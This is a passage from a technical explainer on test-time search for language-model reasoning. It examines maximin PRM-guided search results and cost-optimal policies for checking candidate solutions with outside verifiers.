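The published accuracies give average gains of 3 to 28%, not the stated 17 to 35%. The overall average is 17%, or about two percentage points. The paper's text gives different figures for Phi on AIME 2024 with the larger budget, a rise from 6.7% to 13.3%. Using these would raise the average gain in the last row to 30%, but the range still wouldn't match the stated one.

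The AIME results account for most of the relative gain. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the doubling of Phi's accuracy from 4.4% to 8.9% means 1.3 more problems solved, averaged over three runs. On GSM8K and MATH-500 alone, the average relative gain is 2.5%.

In the paper's experiments, maximin search had the best result outright in 10 of 16 settings and tied for best in four. In the other two, ordinary PRM-guided search and a beam search without a PRM did better. Maximin search scored 1.4 points higher than best-of-N on average. The improvement is modest, but the rule needs no training and added only 0.27% to the running time with 16 candidates.

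On 100 MATH-500 problems, maximin search beat a beam search without a PRM by 8.0 points at a temperature of 0.3, 4.6 at 0.7 and 4.0 at 1.0. The advantage was largest at the lowest temperature, where candidates tend to be most alike, as we would expect if maximin search works by preventing similar prefixes from filling the beam. But this evidence is indirect, because temperature also affects the quality of the candidates, and with only 100 problems, the difference between 8 and 4 points could be chance.

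When the researchers added noise to the step scores, maximin search lost less accuracy than ordinary PRM-guided search. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 reduced accuracy by a relative 5.4% for maximin search and 16.9% for ordinary search. The noise didn't affect the internal vectors, so maximin search could still keep a varied beam when the scores were nearly useless. This shows that variety helps, but it doesn't mean that maximin search could distinguish a correct prefix from a near-identical wrong one.

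Other tests on the same 100 problems show how much the rule depends on its settings. With B fixed at 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, accuracy was 71%, 78%, 77% and 74%. Choosing B for each set of candidates, based on how much the step scores varied within a solution, gave 79%. Accuracy fell to 74% when the similarity measure included the vectors' lengths as well as their directions.

### Checks outside the scorer

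A program can sometimes separate two candidates by checking their answers, whatever their scores. If two candidates solve 3(x − 2) = x + 8 and get x = 7 and x = 1, substituting 7 gives 15 on both sides, while substituting 1 gives −3 on the left and 9 on the right. Single steps can also be easy to test. If one candidate expands the left side to 3x − 6 and the other to 3x + 6, the program can set x = 0, where the original left side and 3x − 6 both equal −6 but 3x + 6 equals 6.

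The check has to test the property in doubt. In the fertilizer problem, a solver would not catch the wrong inequality sign, because it finds the best plan for whatever model it receives. A program that checked whether the plan supplies 13 units of nitrogen would catch the error. The agent that failed the database task had run a test, but the test compared the wrong things.

Checks such as running a large test suite or compiling a formal proof can cost far more than scoring. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out when a check is worth its cost. They assume that the system can keep generating candidates until one passes. Let g be the cost of generating and scoring one candidate, v the cost of one check, and h(r) the chance that a candidate with score r passes. The cheapest policy checks a candidate if h(r) is above a threshold τ, which solves

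v · E[ max( h(r) − τ, 0 ) ] = τ · g,

where E is the average over the scores of new candidates. The expected total cost is then v/τ.

Suppose half of all candidates get a high score, and 60% of those pass. The other half get a low score, and 10% of those pass. Generating and scoring a candidate takes 1 unit of compute.

| Cost of a check | Threshold τ | Best policy | Its expected cost | Cost of the other policy |
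|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.43 | Check only high scores | 11.7 | 17.1, checking everything |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | Check everything | 3.1 | 3.5, checking only high scores |

Scores matter mainly when checking a candidate takes a lot of time or compute. They then determine which candidates are worth checking, but they don't have to rank the leaders perfectly. If two near-identical candidates lead and exactly one is right, at most two checks will find it, so the scorer's failure to separate them leads to at most one extra check, not a wrong answer.

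The policy uses only the scores, so it could be improved for similar candidates. If one candidate fails, a reworded version of it will almost certainly fail too, so there is little reason to check it. But a candidate that differs from the failed one in a single sign may pass. A system that could tell a rewording from a mathematical change would skip the reworded candidate and check the one with the different sign next.

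Because h is unknown in practice, Dughmi and colleagues propose an algorithm that starts with a small budget and increases it in rounds, each time generating more candidates and checking those with the highest scores. They prove that its expected compute is at most 154 times that of the best policy with full knowledge of h. This is a worst-case limit, and the algorithm did much better in their experiments. To reach a 100% success rate, the best fixed plan needed 2.9 times as much compute as the algorithm on HMMT problems and 5.5 times as much on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Fixed plans that used the same average compute as the algorithm succeeded on 74.4% of HMMT trials and 88% of LiveCodeBench trials.

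These experiments included only problems with at least one correct candidate. The HMMT check also compared answers with the known solution, which wouldn't be available for a new problem. Tests, substitution or a formal proof would have to replace that comparison.

The guarantee depends on higher-scoring candidates being at least as likely to pass, and the researchers found support for this condition on their mathematics and programming problems. The condition concerns average success at each score, so it allows an occasional wrong candidate to narrowly outscore a right one. It fails if a scorer systematically gives its highest scores to wrong solutions, as Skywork's PRM may have done on the easy problems studied by Li and colleagues. Checking from the top down would then use the checking budget on the worst candidates.

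Outside checks could also help identify the cause of ranking errors. Whenever the top-ranked candidate fails a check and a lower-ranked one passes, a system could record the score gap and the similarity between the two. If the passing candidate is usually more similar to the failed one than the other correct candidates are, similarity is a likely cause. Otherwise, the scorer probably has trouble with certain kinds of error, regardless of how similar the candidates are.
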